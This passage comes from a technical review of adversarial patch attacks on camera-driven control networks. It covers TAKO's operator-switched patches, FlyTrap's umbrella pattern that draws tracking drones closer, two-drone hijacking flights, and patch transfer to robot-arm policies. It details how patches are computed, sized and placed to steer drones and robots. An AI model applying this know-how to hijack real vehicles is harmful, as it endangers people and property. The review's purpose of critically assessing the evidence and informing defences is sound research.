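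*Beyond Crash* reports a compliance rate of 100% in both physical settings, meaning that the victim went through the whole preset sequence. In simulation, the rate instead measures how much of the attacker's route the victim covered. Because the physical test had no attacker-chosen destination, it supports the claim that a displayed patch can push a real vehicle's steering in a chosen direction for several seconds, but it does not confirm the route-following seen in simulation.

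### A human operator with four patches

In TAKO (Test-time Adversarial Takeover, June 2026), a human operator replaces the correction rule. Yin and colleagues computed one patch for each of four directions, and the operator switches among them with a keyboard. While the operator holds a key, the corresponding patch appears in the victim's camera stream. When the operator releases the key, the victim returns to its normal behaviour.

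The attacked systems use diffusion policies or closely related ones. These networks plan a short sequence of actions at once by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes, each guided by features from the camera image. The system carries out part of the plan and then takes a new image.

To compute the patch for direction $c$, Yin and colleagues minimise

$$L_c(P) = -\sigma_c\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{t,\,d_c}(o, P)\Big]$$

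Here $o$ is an observation from the victim's training data, $H$ is the number of planned actions, and $a_{t,d_c}(o,P)$ is the part of action $t$ that lies along axis $d_c$ when patch $P$ is in the image. The sign $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1 and sets the direction along that axis. Minimising the loss maximises the average planned movement in the chosen direction. The attacker specifies only this direction, whereas Hanfeld and colleagues specify exact false positions. Each patch takes about ten minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

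The patch's effect persists through the refinement passes because the same corrupted features guide every pass. In one task, raising the number of passes during patch computation from 3 to 20 changed the average shift in planned actions only slightly, from 140 to 152 pixels.

Yin and colleagues tested four tasks. In PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the policy sees the scene from above. In DeliverDrone, a simulated quadrotor flies over about 10 by 10 metres of ground to deliver a package to a landing pad, and the policy again sees the scene from above. In SimNav, a simulated robot with a forward-facing camera moves through rooms. RealNav uses a real wheeled robot in a corridor. Four researchers acted as operators, and each made ten attempts per task to steer towards a goal that only the operators could see.

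| Task | Patch shifts the planned actions in the intended direction | Attacker's goal reached with TAKO | Attacker's goal reached with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 98.5% to 99.2% of images | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| DeliverDrone | 99.5% to 100% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| SimNav | 66% to 70% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| RealNav | 75% to 97% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The ranges cover three methods of generating the actions. Forty successes in forty attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 91%, which would still be very high.

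SimNav is the most informative of the four because its patches had the intended effect on only about 70% of images, where chance would give 50%. Suppose that each decision moves the victim one step, in the intended direction with probability $p$ and in the opposite direction otherwise. The average progress per decision is then $2p - 1$ steps, or 0.4 steps when $p$ is 0.7. Fifty decisions bring the victim about 20 steps closer on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 steps if the failures are independent. An operator who can see the victim can handle this uncertainty by holding the key until the victim arrives, but an attacker who cannot see it has no such option. JackZebra's failed switches are consistent with the same explanation.

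The comparison with the baseline is less informative than the 40 against 0 result makes it look. To compute a baseline patch, Yin and colleagues move the goal in the scene, record the actions the victim's network plans, and search for a patch that produces the same actions when the goal is back in its original place. This works only if the network can reach the moved goal. In PushT, with no patch and the target moved, the victim failed all 40 attempts and planned almost the same actions wherever the target was. The baseline patches therefore imitated a policy that could not do the task either. Patches computed for a fixed action in each direction would have been a stronger baseline.

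### What switching adds

A separate PushT experiment better measures what the operator contributes. Yin and colleagues took the same four patches and either held a single patch for all 150 steps or had a person switch patches in response to the victim's movement. They ran ten pairs of trials for each direction and measured how far the disc strayed sideways from the intended line.

The disc drifted further and further from the line when the attacker held a patch, but switching patches kept the drift low in all four directions. The difference was statistically significant in each direction. Both methods used the same patches, so the benefit came from the corrections.

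The formula for the patches helps to explain the drift, because it rewards movement along one axis without penalizing movement along the other. On stored PushT images, the patches shifted the planned actions by 146 pixels in the intended direction and 172 pixels in total, so very roughly 90 pixels of the shift went sideways. If the sideways shift is similar from one image to the next, it adds up for as long as the attacker holds the patch. An operator who sees the disc stray to the left can cancel the drift by briefly pressing "right".

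Yin and colleagues did not report trying a penalty on sideways movement, which might reduce the drift of a held patch. Their comparison shows that these patches need an operator, but it does not rule out a better fixed pattern. The lane changes in DeepManeuver show that a fixed pattern can work over a short distance.

### Why forty out of forty does not carry over to a printed patch

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs white-box access to the network and inserts the patch digitally into the camera stream. Even when a real robot moved through a real corridor, software added the patch to its camera images, and no physical patch was in view.

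A digitally inserted patch covers the same 25% of the image however the drone turns, and it works for as long as the operator wants. This avoids the main limitation of a stationary poster, which can leave the camera's view when the drone turns. None of the turns in the earlier example of a drone approaching a poster could have ended the exposure to a digital patch. For DeliverDrone, which views the scene from above, a physical equivalent would be a large sheet that travels with the drone. If the camera has a 60° field of view and the drone flies at 3 metres, a square sheet on the ground would have to be about 1.7 metres wide to fill a quarter of the image.

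Smaller patches gave the operator less control. Yin and colleagues tested this only in PushT, where the workspace is 512 pixels wide.

| Share of the image | Images with a shift in the intended direction | Average shift | Could the operator steer the disc? | Could the operator push the block to a chosen place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 79% | 37 pixels | no | no result reported |
| 11% | 94% | 93 pixels | yes | with difficulty |
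| 25% | 98% | 146 pixels | yes | yes |

The smallest patch pushed in the intended direction on a larger share of images than the SimNav patches did, but each push was too weak for the operator to steer with. The share of correct directions is therefore not enough to judge a patch. For a forward-facing drone camera with a square image and the 87° lens assumed earlier, a 60-centimetre poster covers 11% of the image at about 95 centimetres and 25% at about 63. If a drone needed patches as large as those in PushT, an attacker would have to hold such a poster within a metre of the camera.

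The patch's effect also depended heavily on its position in the image. A patch covering 11% of the image and computed for "right" shifted the actions by 120 pixels when placed at the right-hand edge, 97 at the centre, 29 at the top edge and 6 in the top left corner. In flight, a printed patch moves through the image with every turn and tilt, so its strength could change by a large factor within a second. An operator could correct for some of this, but only while at least one patch was working.

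In other ways the digital patch is weaker than a printed one could be. Yin and colleagues let each colour value change by at most a quarter of its full range, so the background partly showed through the patch. Removing that limit in the PushT task raised the average shift from 146 to 187 pixels. A printed patch can cover the background completely, but it must still work after the printer, lighting and camera change how it looks.

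### Pushing off course and leading along a path

A fixed pattern can push a vehicle off course without the attacker having to react. In DeepManeuver, a fixed pattern drove the car off the road on about half of all drives, and Boloor and colleagues' fixed painted lines sent a car into the wrong lane. The attacker has less control over the direction than these results suggest, because the network's training made it much easier to push the car to one side than to the other.

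Fixed patterns have also led vehicles along chosen paths in two kinds of favourable conditions. At a junction, a single well-placed deflection puts the vehicle on the attacker's route, and its normal driving keeps it there. Over a short stretch of road, the attacker can simulate the vehicle's movements in advance and design the pattern to produce the whole manoeuvre. Both approaches depend on the vehicle arriving roughly where the attacker expects. A drone that reaches the poster half a metre higher than expected, or turned by 20°, sees a different sequence of images from the one the attacker computed.

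An attacker who can react no longer has to predict most of what the victim will do. JackZebra and TAKO both led victims over longer paths with patches that often failed, because the attacker could see each failure and correct it. But the attacker has to watch the victim and keep a working patch in front of its camera throughout, which is why the patch goes on a second drone. Corrections also take time. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to respond, so if a drone flies past a poster in a second and a half, there is time for only a few corrections, even if the poster were a screen whose image the attacker could change.

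None of the tests on wheeled vehicles combined a patch in front of a real camera, an attacker who reacts and a real vehicle that moves in response. In JackZebra's physical test, the attacker did not react, and TAKO's corridor robot test had no patch in front of the camera. Their successes support different parts of the takeover claim. Combining them to support the whole claim assumes that a physical patch would stay strong enough for long enough while the attacker steers.

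## What printed patches have done in real flight

Hanfeld and colleagues ran flights with two drones that combined a printed patch, an attacker that reacts and a real victim in motion, which the tests on wheeled vehicles had not done. The *FlyTrap* experiments also put printed patterns in front of flying drones, but those drones used a different kind of network. The victims reacted in both cases. The strength of this evidence for the takeover claim depends on where the drones would have flown without the pattern and how often the result repeats.

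### What a flight test has to show

An attacker controls a drone's flight path only if the drone stays close to the path the attacker chose. A flight test should therefore measure how far the drone strays from a path the attacker chose before takeoff. Deviation from the drone's normal path is not enough to show control, because a drone that swerves into a wall also leaves its normal path.

Even the right measure can mislead. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to move from side to side in a sine wave, half a metre each way. A drone that ignores the attacker and hovers in the middle is on average 0.32 metres from where the attacker wants it. A drone that follows the whole wave but lags behind by a phase angle $\varphi$ has an average deviation of

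$$\bar{e} = \frac{4A}{\pi}\,\sin\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

where $A$ is the half-metre amplitude. With a lag of a sixth of a cycle, this also comes to 0.32 metres. The average alone can't distinguish a drone that obeys slightly late from one that does not obey at all, so a test should also report the lag or plot both paths over time.

The test also needs comparison flights with no board, which show the drone's usual behaviour. Flights with a blank board of the same size show the effect of any large object in view, since a drone may brake or turn because something blocks the scene. Flights with a random pattern of similar contrast and equally coarse detail show the effect of a conspicuous texture. Only the difference between the drone's response to the random pattern and its response to the computed one is due to the computation. If a second drone carries the patch, it has to fly the same manoeuvres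 with the blank and random boards.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a success rate can be misleading without such comparisons. Its attack, DERAIL, targets four driving networks that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best one. The researchers digitally pasted patches onto a nearby vehicle in recorded scenes and counted an attack as successful if the driving score fell at all. On one recorded drive, a random texture had a 100% success rate against the network GTRS-Aug, although the score fell by only about 0.01% and the collision rate did not change. The researchers call this figure spurious.

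The same random texture had a larger effect on another network, DiffusionDrive, raising its collision rate from 16.7% to 25%. The computed patch raised it to 33.3%. Bouzidi and colleagues write that the random texture left collision rates unchanged on all four networks, which contradicts their own table. All the collision rates for this drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the three figures probably stand for two, three and four collisions in 12 scenes. A difference of one scene is very weak evidence that either the random texture or the computed patch had any effect.

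Results for about half of the benchmark's test drives are more informative:

| Driving network | "Success" of random texture | "Success" of computed patch | Collisions: no patch, random, computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45% | 69% | 1.3%, 2.2%, 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55% | 61% | 9.3%, 9.2%, 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 48% | 51% | 2.6%, 2.6%, 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 42% | 52% | 0.7%, 0.7%, 2.9% |

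The random texture was counted as a success about half the time, as expected by chance. On GTRS-Aug, the two patterns had almost equal success rates, but the computed patch more than tripled the collision rate, while the random texture did not change it. Anyone judging by success rate alone would therefore see an effect from the random texture that wasn't there and miss the computed patch's effect on collisions. A drone test that counted any deviation as a success could be misleading in the same way.

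Repetition matters because a few successful flights are compatible with a mediocre attack. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ independent flights is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Flights, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% |
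| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

These bounds hold only for the conditions the flights sampled. Twenty flights from one starting mark, with one printed sheet on one afternoon, are weak evidence of what would happen in another room or with another print.

The researchers could also pick the target side, left or right, at random before each flight. A drone that always drifts to the right would then reach the target side about half the time. If the drone reached the target side on 15 of 20 flights, the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be about 2%. This would test the takeover claim, which is about choosing the drone's direction and not just making it swerve.

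### Two drones and a person in one room

For their flights, Hanfeld and colleagues computed two patches for five false positions, and the attacking drone carried one patch on each side. The attacker aimed to move the victim along a smooth curve, up to half a metre to either side, at a constant height and without moving it forwards or backwards. They measured how far the victim strayed from this curve in three situations.

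| In the room with the victim | Mean deviation from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| a person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| the attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| a person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The flight with only a person tested whether the victim's control software worked, and the drone did follow the person. The 0.57-metre deviation therefore depends on where the person walked, which makes it a poor baseline for judging the other two figures. It would have been small even without an attack if the person had walked along the attacker's curve, and much larger if they had walked to the far end of the room.

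With only the attacking drone in the room, the victim followed it, but the deviation fell by just 10 centimetres, to nearly half the width of the path. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the patch causes so much drag that the attacking drone cannot fly fast. This is plausible, because if the curve was a sine wave, a victim that followed all of it about a quarter of a cycle late would have a mean deviation of 0.47 metres. But judged by mean deviation alone, the attack did worse than leaving the victim hovering at the centre of the curve. There, the victim would never have been more than 0.5 metres from the attacker's chosen position, and on a sine wave it would have averaged 0.32 metres.

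The lowest figure, 0.34 metres, comes from the flight with both a person and the attacking drone. Hanfeld and colleagues report that the person drew the victim away from the attacker in the second half, and that the person's route happened to keep the victim closer to the attacker's curve. Part of this best result therefore comes from the victim following the person as it normally would, so the figure doesn't show that the attack works better with a person in view. A fair comparison would need the person to walk the same route with and without the attacking drone.

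In these tests, a printed sheet on a moving drone, seen through a real camera, distracted a person-following drone from the person for part of a flight, which no result on stored images could show. This counts against any version of the attenuation claim in which the control layers absorb nearly all of the patch's effect. Hanfeld and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the patches force the victim to follow the attacker's path, but the measured deviations, a third to a half of the path's width, do not support this.

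It is also unclear how much of the distraction came from the computed patterns. PULP-Frontnet outputs a person's position for every image, even when nobody is there. In an otherwise empty room, a drone carrying a large sheet of paper is probably the most conspicuous thing in view, and the victim drone might have followed it whatever was printed on the sheet. Hanfeld and colleagues compared their patches with random noise on stored images, but they report no flight with a random pattern or with a blank sheet, which would have tested this.

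Hanfeld and colleagues also don't give the number of flights. The standard deviations may describe how the deviation varied within a single flight rather than between flights. A drone's position depends heavily on where it was a moment earlier, so even thousands of measurements from one flight can't show whether a 10-centimetre difference would appear again.

The gap between the offline and flight results does not settle the dispute between the takeover and attenuation claims either. On stored images, the patches moved the network's output to within a few centimetres of its target, while in flight the victim was tens of centimetres from the attacker's path. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's drone being too slow, not to the victim's filters, so a faster drone or a lighter patch might reduce the deviation considerably. Measuring how much the victim's control layers absorb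 would require recording the network's output during the flight and comparing it with the victim's movement.

### An umbrella that draws tracking drones closer

*FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, presented at a security symposium in February 2026, examines drones that follow a person the user has selected on a screen. A tracking network compares each new image with the first one and returns a box around the person and a confidence value. A separate controller turns the drone to keep the box in the centre and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone flies forwards.

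The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker lock onto a small part of the umbrella instead of the person. The box shrinks, although nobody has moved, and the drone flies closer to make up for it. An object of width $s$ at distance $d$ appears with a width proportional to $s/d$, so the geometry gives the distance at which the drone stops:

$$\frac{r\,s_u}{d} = \frac{s_h}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

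Here $d_0$ is the starting distance, $s_h$ the width of the person, $s_u$ the width of the umbrella and $r$ the share of the umbrella's width that the false box covers. If the umbrella and the person are equally wide and the box covers a third of the umbrella, a drone that started at 9 metres stops at 3. (*FlyTrap* defines $r$ as a ratio of areas, but the derivation works only for widths. A box covering a quarter of the umbrella's area would halve the distance, not quarter it.)

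A pattern that always attracts the tracker to the same spot can bring the drone only to a fixed fraction of its starting distance. To pull it closer, the share $r$ must keep falling as the drone approaches. The study's closed-loop design therefore simulates the approach while computing the pattern. It renders the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and, at each one, sets a box size small enough to draw the drone to the next. This produces a single printed pattern with structures nested inside one another, so the tracker locks onto a smaller part as the camera gets closer. The attacker can also keep pointing the umbrella at the drone, which exposes the camera to the pattern for longer than a poster could.

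#### Tests with the drone carried by hand

The study's introduction reports a 100% success rate for physical closed-loop tests with white-box access. In those tests, a researcher carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the tracking box regained its original size. The place and the person were the same as in the videos used to compute the patterns.

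With the closed-loop design, the patterns brought the drone to within half a metre from all seven starting distances for both networks on which the researchers tried it. None of the patterns computed without it did so for any of the four networks tested, although nearly all of them brought the drone to within 6 metres. This is expected from the geometry when a pattern holds the tracker on one spot.

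Some tests started less than 9 metres away, a range at which a net gun could capture the drone, so the success rates for coming within that distance are weaker evidence. With only seven trials, all successful, the lower bound on the true rate is also just 65%. The tests used a real print and a real camera, but a person walking forwards does not reproduce a drone's tilt, vibration or inertia.

Feedback helped this attack. Against one of the networks, SiamRPN with an AlexNet image encoder, the pattern scored only 17% on stored video by a strict measure that averages over many thresholds for box size and confidence, but it brought the drone to within 6 metres in every hand-carried test. A moderately smaller box is enough to start the approach, and the pattern then looks larger to the camera as the drone gets closer. A single-frame score can therefore understate the closed-loop effect of an attack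 that draws a drone in.

#### Flights with commercial drones

The researchers also flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to their tracking networks.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
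| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

At half a metre, the attacker can hit the drone with the umbrella, so a success by this measure does not mean that the drone crashed on its own. The one-sided 95% lower bounds on the success rate are about 30% for six successes in ten flights and 49% for eight in ten. *FlyTrap* suggests that the two lightest drones lack the tracking checks that the Mini 4 Pro has.

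A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen supports the proposed mechanism. DJI's tracking box shrinks to a small region of the umbrella, and the drone then flies forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. This links the network's wrong output to the movement that followed, which the mean deviations from the two-drone flights cannot do.

None of the study's commercial drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person behind an umbrella is not enough. If each drone faced it ten times, a difference as large as six successes against none would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, while three against none would be much weaker evidence. Another patterned umbrella with a similar brightness distribution failed on all three drones, which makes brightness an unlikely explanation.

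Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a small standing person. Another possible explanation is that a tracker following a person will lock onto any picture of a smaller person. The umbrella's pattern was computed without the closed-loop design, so the commercial flights do not test that design.

The researchers tested printed photographs of the person being tracked on stored video. The photographs scored 36%, about the same as patterns computed without the closed-loop design (34%) and below patterns computed with it (54%). When both the person and the place were new, the photographs scored 13% and the closed-loop patterns scored 34%. The study reports no flights with a photograph. The lack of flights hardly matters to someone who wants to catch a drone, but such flights would show whether the commercial drones' weakness requires a computed pattern.

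*FlyTrap* fools an object tracker that feeds a distance controller. It is good evidence that a printed pattern can influence a drone's flight in closed loop, but it does not show that a pattern can steer an end-to-end policy. The attack only draws the drone towards the umbrella, so to lead it along a chosen path, the attacker would presumably have to walk that path carrying the umbrella. A tracking drone would follow a walking person even without the pattern.

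### What is lost between the screen and the camera

A pattern that works in a stored image may not work once it has been printed, lit by the room and captured by the drone's camera. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that these steps can change which attack works best. Their patches were meant to hide cars from an overhead detector. One layout was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and another was a set of strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long.

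On screen, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof sheet by 73%. When the patches were printed and recorded from a height of about 40 metres, the roof sheet worked better. The detector kept 20% to 34% of its normal confidence with the sheet, but 43% and 75% in the two recordings with strips. Woo and Lee's explanation is that the sheet moves with the car, whereas small placement errors or a change in camera angle alter how the strips line up with it.

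The on-screen and recorded measures differ, and the table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the recordings may be older than the paper. The physical results also include no random pattern. On screen, a random sheet on the roof lowered confidence by 29%, so part of the effect in the recordings may come from covering the roof. The reversal is still a warning for attacks on drones, because Hanfeld and colleagues optimise where each patch should appear in the victim's image, and an attacking drone that drifts loses some of that alignment.

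The effect of lighting varied. With the roof sheet in the car park, the detector kept 21% of its confidence in a shaded recording and 51% and 75% in two sunlit ones. For one car in the street, sun and shade made almost no difference. Attackers can try to prepare for such changes by simulating them, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patches did not improve them, because the detector's confidence fell less. But the patches computed with simulated weather reduced the detector's overall accuracy more in all three layouts tested on screen. Only recordings with the printed patches could show which measure is the better guide.

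The pattern must also suit the camera. Woo and Lee penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a printer and a distant camera tend to blur. Without this penalty, the strips lowered confidence by 33% on screen. A moderate penalty increased the drop to about 80%, but a very strong one made the pattern almost uniform and reduced the drop to 47%. A useful pattern therefore needs some contrast between neighbouring areas that are large enough for the camera to distinguish.

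This is harder on a nano-drone. The camera image from the hand-carried *FlyTrap* drone was 640 pixels wide, and the attacks started from as far as 12 metres. With the same lens angle, an image 160 pixels wide, as in PULP-Frontnet, would have as many pixels across the umbrella at 3 metres. If the umbrella was about a metre wide, a 30-centimetre board would have to be within 90 centimetres to cover as many pixels. This is only a rough guide because the networks differ, but it suggests an attacking drone would have to fly very close to its victim.

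Motion blur removes further detail. With an assumed 60° lens, a 160-pixel image and a 20-millisecond exposure, a drone turning at 0.8 radians per second blurs the image by about 2 pixels. A 30-centimetre board at 2 metres is 21 pixels wide, so if its pattern is a five-by-five grid, each square is about 4 pixels wide and the blur covers half of it. If the drone tips forwards at 3 radians per second, the blur is about 8 pixels, or two whole squares. The blur is worst when the drone starts to turn or change speed, which is when a reactive attacker most needs the patch to work.

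Viewing angle has a similar effect. In simulations for *FlyTrap*, the attack worked about equally well for pointing errors of up to 10° but lost much of its effect at 30°. A flat board turned by 30° keeps 87% of its apparent width, so the reduced width alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The computation of the pattern had covered errors of only 5° in each direction. A person can aim an umbrella to within 30°, but a poster on a corridor wall can't be turned towards the drone. If the wall is 1 metre to the side of the drone's path, the drone sees a poster 2 metres ahead at 63°, which reduces the poster's apparent width by more than half.

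These losses tend to occur together because a drone that reacts to the patch tilts, turns and moves closer or farther away. Testing each loss separately on stored images can therefore miss the moments when the patch fails. Logging the network's output during repeated approaches, some with the computed pattern and some with a random one, would show the distances and angles at which the two patterns differ in effect.

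### Networks that output the command themselves

None of these flights used a network that turns an image directly into a steering value, as DroNet and PULP-DroNet do. Drones running those networks don't follow a person or maintain a distance, and their collision output may stop them in front of any board, whatever is printed on it.

Other physical tests address parts of the problem. Nemcovsky and colleagues placed patches in real scenes to attack visual odometry, which estimates how far a camera has moved. Hanfeld and colleagues describe a severe effect on the estimated distance, but an error in that estimate is not a measured change in flight path. They also cite an attack by Raja and colleagues on a bridge-inspection drone, where the network's output does not influence the flight. In the TAKO experiments, the operators did steer through a network that outputs actions, but software inserted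 the patches into the images.

The two-drone flights are the nearest physical evidence for PULP-DroNet, because PULP-Frontnet was also built for a palm-sized drone with a small greyscale camera. Printing a patch and viewing it through the camera should therefore degrade it by a similar amount, but a false position gives the drone a place to fly to, whereas a false steering value only sets a rate of turn. Researchers could test this by hanging the same board at a corridor junction, choosing the left or right branch at random before each flight, and logging the steering and collision outputs along with the drone's path. If the drone stopped as often in front of the blank board as in front of the one with the computed pattern, the stops would not be evidence that the pattern caused them.

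## What the attacker has to know about the network

Most of the attacks described so far compute the patch on an exact copy of the victim's network. Because the attacker has the network's parameters, a program can calculate how every pixel affects the output in one backward pass. An attacker without the parameters can change one pixel at a time and rerun the network to see how the output changes, but for a patch of 50 × 50 pixels this takes 2,500 runs per image at every step of the optimization. Some search methods need fewer runs, but they suit simple patterns, such as the painted lines that Boloor and colleagues used.

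White-box tests are also useful as a worst case. If a patch computed with full knowledge of the network can't steer a drone, one computed with less knowledge probably can't either.

White-box access is realistic when a laboratory or hobbyist flies one of the public networks unchanged. Commercial makers don't publish their networks, but an attacker can buy the same model of drone and try patterns on it, as *FlyTrap* did with consumer drones. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes another method, which uses a substitute network. The attacker feeds images to the victim network, records its outputs, trains a second network to imitate them and computes the attack on the second network. This is harder with a drone that processes everything on board, because an outsider sees only how it flies.

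### A copy that differs by rounding

The 8-bit networks on nano-drones are products of quantisation, which replaces each 32-bit weight $w$ with a small integer $q$ and a step size $s$ that many weights share:

$$w \approx s\,q, \qquad q = \text{round}(w/s)$$

With 8 bits, $q$ can take 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 and each weight changes by at most about 0.004. These errors are tiny, but a network adds up many of them.

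Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish two ways of quantising a network. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished network. Quantisation-aware training lets the network adapt to the rounding during training, so the final weights can differ from the originals by more than the rounding itself.

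Hanfeld and colleagues measured the effect on PULP-Frontnet, whose quantised version is also public. They computed a single patch for two false positions, once on the full-precision network and once on the quantised one. They tested every patch on the quantised network because the drone runs that version. The table gives the average test losses, with the reported standard deviations in brackets.

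| Method | Patch computed on full-precision network | Patch computed on quantised network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed placement | 0.401 (0.286) | 0.162 (0.066) |
| Joint optimisation | 0.052 (0.004) | 0.046 (0.024) |
| Split optimisation | 0.192 (0.138) | 0.048 (0.012) |
| Hybrid optimisation | 0.053 (0.039) | 0.051 (0.015) |

If the losses are in metres, a jointly optimised patch computed on the wrong version of the network still puts the false person about 5 centimetres from the target. Computing it on the right version brings the false person 6 millimetres closer, which Hanfeld and colleagues report as a 12% improvement. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 8 millimetres if the standard deviations describe ten repeated computations, as they do in the paper's main comparison.

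The mismatch can matter a great deal for the other methods. The average error rises from 16 to 40 centimetres with fixed placement and from 5 to 19 centimetres with split optimisation. Chance may explain part of the first gap, because the fixed method leaves the patch at a random spot and the two sets of runs may have used different spots. The second gap is stronger evidence, because in the earlier single-patch paper split and hybrid patches performed almost equally well on the full-precision network, but here the split patches have more than three times the hybrid patches' loss.

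A small mismatch between the attacker's copy and the deployed network makes the attacker's tests less reliable, but it doesn't protect the drone. Two patches that perform equally well on the copy can perform very differently on the drone. With PULP-Frontnet, the attacker can avoid this problem by using the public quantised weights. But Hanfeld and colleagues loaded the stored integers into a floating-point model, which may not reproduce every rounding step on the drone's processor.

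Results from image classifiers are also mixed. Guesmi and colleagues computed patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on quantised versions. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the success rate against one network fell from 86% to 83% at 8 bits and to 73% at 2 bits. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the success rate against another network fell from 89% to 60% at 8 bits. The researchers fairly conclude that quantisation does not neutralise patches, though it removed about a third of the successes on ImageNet. They attribute the patches' persistence to strong local contrast, which still produces large responses inside a quantised network. Faint perturbations depend on finer details that quantisation disturbs more.

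### From one network to another

An attacker without any version of the victim's network has to rely on transfer, where an attack computed on one network also works on another. Deng and colleagues found very little transfer between car-steering networks. They trained three networks of different designs on the same 33,805 road images and computed faint perturbations on each network. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

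With white-box access, four of the five attack methods succeeded on about 98% of images on average. Perturbations reused on a different network succeeded about 4% of the time on average, and the best of 18 combinations reached 30%. The researchers suggest that networks with continuous outputs fit the same data in different ways, so they don't share weaknesses. The success rates also exclude effects below the threshold. A shift of 0.2 counts as a failed attack, but in DroNet it corresponds to 18° of heading, and a persistent error of that size would matter in flight.

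These results are from 2020 and do not involve patches. Patches can transfer much better. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on networks that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers computed one pattern on a policy called FastWAM and used it unchanged on four others, as a 25-centimetre square lying on the table beneath an object the arm had to handle. The results table gives the share of tasks completed, out of 400 attempts per policy and condition, for the more effective of two versions of the pattern.

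| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The computed pattern lowered the success of the four policies the attacker had not used by 38 to 56 percentage points more than the random pattern did. But the effect depended on the task and where the pattern was placed. Cosmos Policy's success fell from 100% to 7% in one group of tasks but only to 74% in another. LaWAM still completed 81% to 91% of its tasks when the pattern lay elsewhere on the table. Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies disrupted a real robot arm, but they give no success rates in the main paper.

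The main limitation for the takeover claim is that the attack is untargeted. It maximises the change in the network's internal values just before they become movements, but is not designed to produce any particular movement. The attacker could choose where the arm failed, though not how, by moving the pattern. When the researchers placed it beneath the second of two objects, the arm had correctly dealt with the first in about 90% of its failed attempts. By analogy, a transferred patch might let an attacker choose where in a corridor a drone goes wrong, but not which way it turns.

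Patches seem to work better when they are computed on a network closely related to the target. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, computed patches on public vision-language networks and tested them on OpenVLA, a robot policy fine-tuned from one of those networks. OpenVLA completed 69% of its tasks with no patch, 49% with a patch of random noise, and 33% with a patch computed on its direct ancestor. It completed 44% with a patch computed on a network that had the same language component but a different image encoder, and 49% with one from a more distant network, the same as with random noise.

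Another attack method shows a similar pattern. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch computed on OpenVLA cut the success rate of a fine-tuned relative from 98% to 6%. When Liu and colleagues used the same method to compute a patch on FastWAM, an unrelated model, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 66% of its tasks. The set-ups differ, so the exact gap between the two results means little.

PULP-DroNet has DroNet's basic design and much of its training data, so a patch made for one may also work on the other. But Deng and colleagues compared networks that also had the same training data, and this was not enough for attacks to transfer between them.

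### What retraining on local images would do

An owner may retrain a public network on images from one building or camera, as Palossi and colleagues did when they added pictures from PULP-DroNet's own camera. *Training on the Fly* describes retraining aboard the drone. Apparently no one has published a test of how retraining changes a patch's effect on a drone, so what follows is inference.

If $x_P$ is an image that contains the patch and retraining changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the new output is roughly

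$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x_P) \approx f_\theta(x_P) + \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_P)}{\partial \theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

The last term is the shift that retraining causes. Ordinary retraining reduces errors on images without a patch and doesn't train the network to ignore one, so any protection is a side effect. After light retraining, a patch should still change the output, but less accurately. This would hinder an attacker who needs a particular false position more than one who only has to push the collision output above 0.7.

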